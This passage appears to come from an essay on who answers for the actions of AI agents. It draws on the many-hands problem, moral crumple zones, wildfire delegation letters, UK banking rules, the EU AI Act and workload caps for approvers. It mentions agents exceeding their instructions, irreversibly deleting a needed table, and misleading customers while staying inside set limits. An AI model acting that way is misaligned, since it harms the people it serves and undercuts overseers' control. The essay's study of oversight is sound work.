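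California now requires robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also send an electronic order that gives a company two minutes to direct its cars out of an area, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The order may be more useful than the phone line, because an assistant can answer promptly and still be unable to move the car. Deputy fire chief Patrick Rabbitt told the March hearing that this sometimes happens, and firefighters then have to move the car themselves.

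People outside a company may also call to report problems with its coding agents. A bank may notice that the agents are sending the same payment repeatedly, or a customer may find private records on a public page. These people can't see the engineer's queue and shouldn't have to wait in it. Whoever answers their call needs the authority and a working button to pause the agents involved, even before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

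## Who answers for a decision that the person at the top never saw?

Pausing the agents limits the damage, but afterwards a person has to answer for it, and a company can't pass that responsibility to its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The company is therefore answerable to outsiders, but the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible within the company.

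Suppose an agent permanently deletes the old orders table, and 11 months later the accounts department needs it for a tax return. A colleague of the engineer at the top had written a rule that treats a table as unused if no program has read it for 60 days. A first-tier reviewer had mistaken the accounts department's objection for a duplicate, closed it and approved the deletion. A manager had doubled the number of agents without adding reviewers. The engineer had accepted the whole arrangement but never saw the deletion request.

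### When everyone contributed

So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the *problem of many hands*. A long chain of command makes the problem worse, because people at each tier can blame those above or below them.

Thompson thinks organisations give up too easily on holding individuals responsible. On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Many of the usual excuses fail when these conditions are applied carefully.

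Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have approved the deletion if the reviewer hadn't, because that person could say the same about the reviewer, and then nobody would be responsible.

Not having seen the request excuses the engineer only if their ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. They didn't have to foresee this particular deletion, only that mistakes of this kind were likely. In the earlier example of a three-tier chain, 14% of serious cases never reached the top, and an engineer who has seen such an estimate, or never asked for one, can't claim to be surprised. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that under negligence law, a company can't use its own agent's unpredictability as a defence, because published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions.

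Thompson argues that people with few options are still responsible for choosing among them. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, for example, but they could have insisted that the companies spend more on safety. The manager might say that competition left no choice, but could likewise have added reviewers or doubled the number of agents more slowly.

Even so, the individual shares of blame may not add up to the harm, since several small mistakes can cause a very large loss. Thompson therefore wants organisations to name overseers who answer for the organisation's design. They would watch for weaknesses in its structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglected this, it would be clear whom to blame, even when many people caused the failure.

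These overseers need to be independent but also know the work well, which is hard because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson also warns against just adding the duty to somebody's existing job. In the engineer's company, a separate person could check how many serious cases each tier loses and how many requests each reviewer receives. The engineer is a poor choice if their bonus depends on how much work the agents finish.

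### When the nearest person takes the blame

An organisation can also be too quick to find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person absorbs the blame for something they could barely control, which protects the technology instead.

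One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take over. Amid many alarms, one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors. Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much the computer flies it.

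In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and only the driver was convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at a phone, so she shared responsibility, but they also criticised how Uber had supervised its drivers.

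A tired approver may be blamed for a workload that someone else set. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. If the agents had been real, a log would have shown who gave those 910 approvals, but not who decided that one person should answer more than 50 prompts in a session. A company should therefore store each approval with the queue length at that moment, the time the approver spent on the request and the information on their screen.

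Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The machine had wrongly indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose, so its operators couldn't notice the fault, and investigators had spent months tracing the cause before the public heard about it. Blame is more likely to fall on the operator soon after a dramatic accident, if the operator seemed to be in control. An engineer who clicked "approve" an hour before an outage fits this description.

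Elish's cases come mainly from American news coverage of a few famous accidents, so they can't show how often this happens. But both failures can easily occur in the same company. After the orders table disappears, the people higher up can each blame someone else, while the reviewer's name is on the approval.

### A signed letter for a wildfire

One remedy is to separate making a decision from answering for it, and to write down who does each. When a wildfire in the United States grows too large for local staff, the agency that manages the land can bring in an incident management team from elsewhere. The agency administrator, the official in charge of the land, gives the team's incident commander a signed *delegation of authority*.

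The letter sets out what the team should achieve, what it should protect first, how the agency wants to control costs, and any constraints, such as keeping bulldozers out of a wilderness area. It also lists what the commander must report to the administrator. Within those terms, the commander sends crews wherever they are needed without asking permission. When the team leaves, the administrator takes back the authority and evaluates the team's work.

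The commander answers for how the team fought the fire, while the administrator answers for the terms of the letter and remains responsible for the land, so neither can claim that the other was supposed to decide.

An executive could give the engineer a similar letter stating how many agents the engineer may run, which systems those agents may change, how many people will review requests, and which events the executive must hear about the same day. This letter would be separate from the standing order described earlier, which tells the agents what they may do. The letter should expire when its assumptions change, for example when the company switches to a new model.

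The letter also protects the engineer. If it allows 100 agents and a manager wants 200, the engineer can refuse until the executive signs a new one. But a vague letter, such as "Use agents responsibly", is worse than none because it would leave the engineer with all of the blame and no clear authority.

### Executives who must take reasonable steps

British financial regulation applies a similar idea to whole departments. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and banks must keep a map showing who is responsible for what.

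If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for the area where the breach happened if that manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament first put the burden of proof on managers, then moved it to the regulators in 2016. Managers still need good records to defend themselves. They may delegate their work, but they must take reasonable steps to choose a suitable person and oversee that person effectively.

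In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't made sure the bank had enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the system. He had to answer for how he had checked the supplier, though the regulator didn't expect him to approve each customer's transfer.

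An executive who buys an automated reviewer for agents is in much the same position. Replaying the company's past mistakes, as suggested earlier, would give stronger evidence of reasonable steps than the vendor's own test results. Regulators have brought few cases like Abarca's, though, and it is hard to tell whether the regime has made banks safer or mainly led managers to keep better records.

### What the person who answers for agents needs

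Under either arrangement, the accountable executive has to approve the agents' limits and understand them well enough to explain them. If only the engineer can explain why agents may archive a table but not delete it, the executive's approval means little.

The executive also needs a record of who or what decided each action. The same executive remains accountable in every row of this table, but the record should also name other people.

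| What settled the action | Who else the record should name |
|---|---|
| A written rule | Whoever wrote the rule and last reviewed it |
| An automated reviewer | Whoever chose the reviewer and tested it |
| An approver | The approver and whoever set their workload |
| The default on silence | Whoever chose that default |

If an agent archives a table because a notice expired unread, somebody still decided that agents may proceed when no one objects. Without the last row, that decision is easy to overlook.

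Approvals in a chat program such as Slack make a poor record. Blycha and colleagues point out that people can edit or delete the messages, and that the messages are separate from the software that enforces the permission. The evidence of what someone approved can therefore differ from what the agent was able to do. In their design, the software carries out only the exact action that the person approved.

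Audits matter only if the executive acts on the results. Suppose an audit shows that approvers catch only one in 20 planted errors after their fiftieth request. If the executive leaves the queue as it is, the next bad approval is more the executive's fault than the approver's.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the work. The engineer needs a button that pauses the agents immediately. The executive needs to be able to withdraw the letter without asking the sales department first, even when that delays a product, because an executive without that power isn't really accountable.

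### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight that apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) mentions agents that sift CVs or manage employees' performance. Agents that tidy a sales database would probably not count. Adding a human approver doesn't help a company avoid the rules, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect the classification.

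The European Commission's *Article 14* covers how providers design these systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

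The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be too short for the orders table, because nobody noticed it was missing for 11 months.

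These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

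Neither article limits an overseer's workload. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read each case, but the Act gives no number to settle this. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on both articles. Its May 2026 draft covered only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Workload is one such cause, and telling tired approvers about automation bias doesn't reduce the number of cases they have to review.

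In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. It asks organisations to limit what agents can do from the start, define which actions need a person's approval, and check that this oversight keeps working. The framework notes that frequent alerts tire people, but it sets no maximum number of requests per person.

Lawmakers have limited this kind of work before. In the 1980s, news reports described American laboratories that rushed through cervical smears and missed cancers. Congress tightened the law in 1988, and federal rules now let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. The laboratory must set a limit for each examiner based on accuracy and review it every six months. Someone must also re-examine at least a tenth of the slides the first examiner judged normal.

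This is a good model for approving agents' actions, because nearly all the slides are harmless and missing one that isn't can be disastrous. A hundred slides in eight hours is about 12 an hour, compared with the 20 requests an hour the engineer could just manage. Agents' requests vary more than slides do, so a legal limit of 100 would be arbitrary. But a company could adopt the method now, with a personal limit for each approver and regular rechecks of what they approved.

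### Approval or control over the limits

Some people hold that nobody can answer for a decision they didn't make. They can point to evidence that accountability makes people more careful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students in a simulated flying task were less prone to automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The experiment doesn't show that the effect would last if people handled hundreds of requests a day, but it is a good reason to make a named person accountable for each important approval.

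If accountability generally required personal approval, though, nobody would answer for most of the work. If 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour, they take 48,000 in an eight-hour day. An engineer who does nothing else can review 160 of those, which leaves 99.7% unapproved.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a person can exercise judgement in advance. Someone who sets the prices at which a computer buys and sells shares can fairly be held responsible for the trades it makes within those settings, even without seeing them. One person can answer for far more decisions this way, much as managers already do for employees with limited powers.

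But whoever writes the limits can leave something out. An agent might keep its prices under a fixed ceiling, deal only with approved customers and still mislead them about what they are buying. Blycha and colleagues propose that a second program compare each action with a broader written standard and send doubtful ones to a person. That program can make mistakes too. The executive should answer for gaps that a competent person would have foreseen, and for how quickly the company closed the others.

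Their design also records every approval against a named person, so that careless approval is "attributable". Used alone, that record would make the approver a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A better part of the proposal requires the written limits to control the number of escalations. If too many arrive, the software narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. Blycha and colleagues haven't yet tested the design in simulations, and they acknowledge that it can't control how carefully a person reads.

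For most of what agents do, control over their limits is a better basis for accountability than personal approval, as long as it includes control over the reviewers' workload. Personal approval is still necessary when an action is irreversible and no rule can reliably tell a good one from a bad one, as with deleting the orders table. The reviewer can fairly answer for that approval if they had the time to check the action, the right information and the authority to refuse. If they had only ten seconds because a manager had doubled the number of agents, the manager should answer for it first.
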